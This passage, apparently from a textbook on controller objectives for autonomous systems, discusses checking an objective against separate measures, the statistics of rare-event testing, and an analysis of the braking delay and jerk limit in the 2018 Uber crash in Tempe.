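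Keeping the seven tests out of the reward was deliberate, and it is good practice for any controller. A measure the controller doesn't optimise shows whether a better score on the objective means better behaviour. If the objective improves while the separate measure gets worse, the objective is the first thing to check. If both are bad, the solver or the model may be at fault. In most of the driving papers that used shaping, the researchers reported other measures but not the reward itself, so readers couldn't tell whether the crashes came from poor optimisation or a poor reward.

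Measures separate from the objective can also mislead. California requires companies to report how often a human takes over from a self-driving system. A cautious safety driver takes over often, which makes the car look worse on that measure and better on collisions. A measure also stops being an independent check once engineers tune the objective's weights until it looks good.

It's hard to establish very low risks by testing alone. If a robot crosses the room $n$ times without contact, the 95% upper confidence limit on its contact probability per crossing is about $3/n$. To show that the probability is below 1 in 100,000, the robot needs 300,000 crossings without contact, or 35 days of continuous driving at 10 s each, with people in the room behaving normally. If an engineer changes the objective's weights in the meantime, the count starts again. The checks on paper can't replace these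 trials, but they can reveal a faulty objective before the engineer runs them.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

Rules outside the objective need the same scrutiny. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's recordings to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

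The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before the impact. The software then classified her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change discarded her earlier positions, so the software failed to predict that she would walk into the vehicle's lane. It recognised the emergency 1.2 s before the impact, when the vehicle was travelling at 43 mph.

The vehicle didn't brake hard even then. Its designers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber told the investigators it had introduced the delay because false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres.

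When the second was over, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the vehicle sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, 0.2 s before it hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down and was streaming a television show on her phone.

This documented choice to limit braking in order to reduce false alarms was a design rule, not a cost function. The NTSB's account describes errors in classification and prediction, a distracted operator, and a company that rarely checked on its operators and had removed the second operator from the vehicle. It doesn't show that a faulty cost function caused the crash.

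The indifference point still helps to judge the rule. Suppose we assign a cost of 1 to a needless emergency stop and 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian. Braking is then the better choice whenever the chance that the hazard is real exceeds about 1 in 100,000. The right threshold may be much higher, because a needless stop can cause another car to run into the back of the vehicle. But for one second, the rule held back the brakes however certain the collision was, and left the response to a person who hadn't been alerted.

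Removing the delay alone might not have helped much, because the limit on sudden changes in braking, which makes for a smooth ride, would have mattered more. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, suggests that braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But with changes limited to 5 m/s³, the software needed more than a second to reach 7 m/s², so even with no delay the vehicle would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

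The ranking test could have exposed the flaw in the second rule without any of this data. It would compare two runs that both end in a collision, one at 39 mph and one at 17 mph. Everyone would choose the slower one, but the rule treated the two as equivalent, so the software didn't brake just to reduce the impact speed. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it also brakes as hard as its limits allow when braking can only make a collision less severe.
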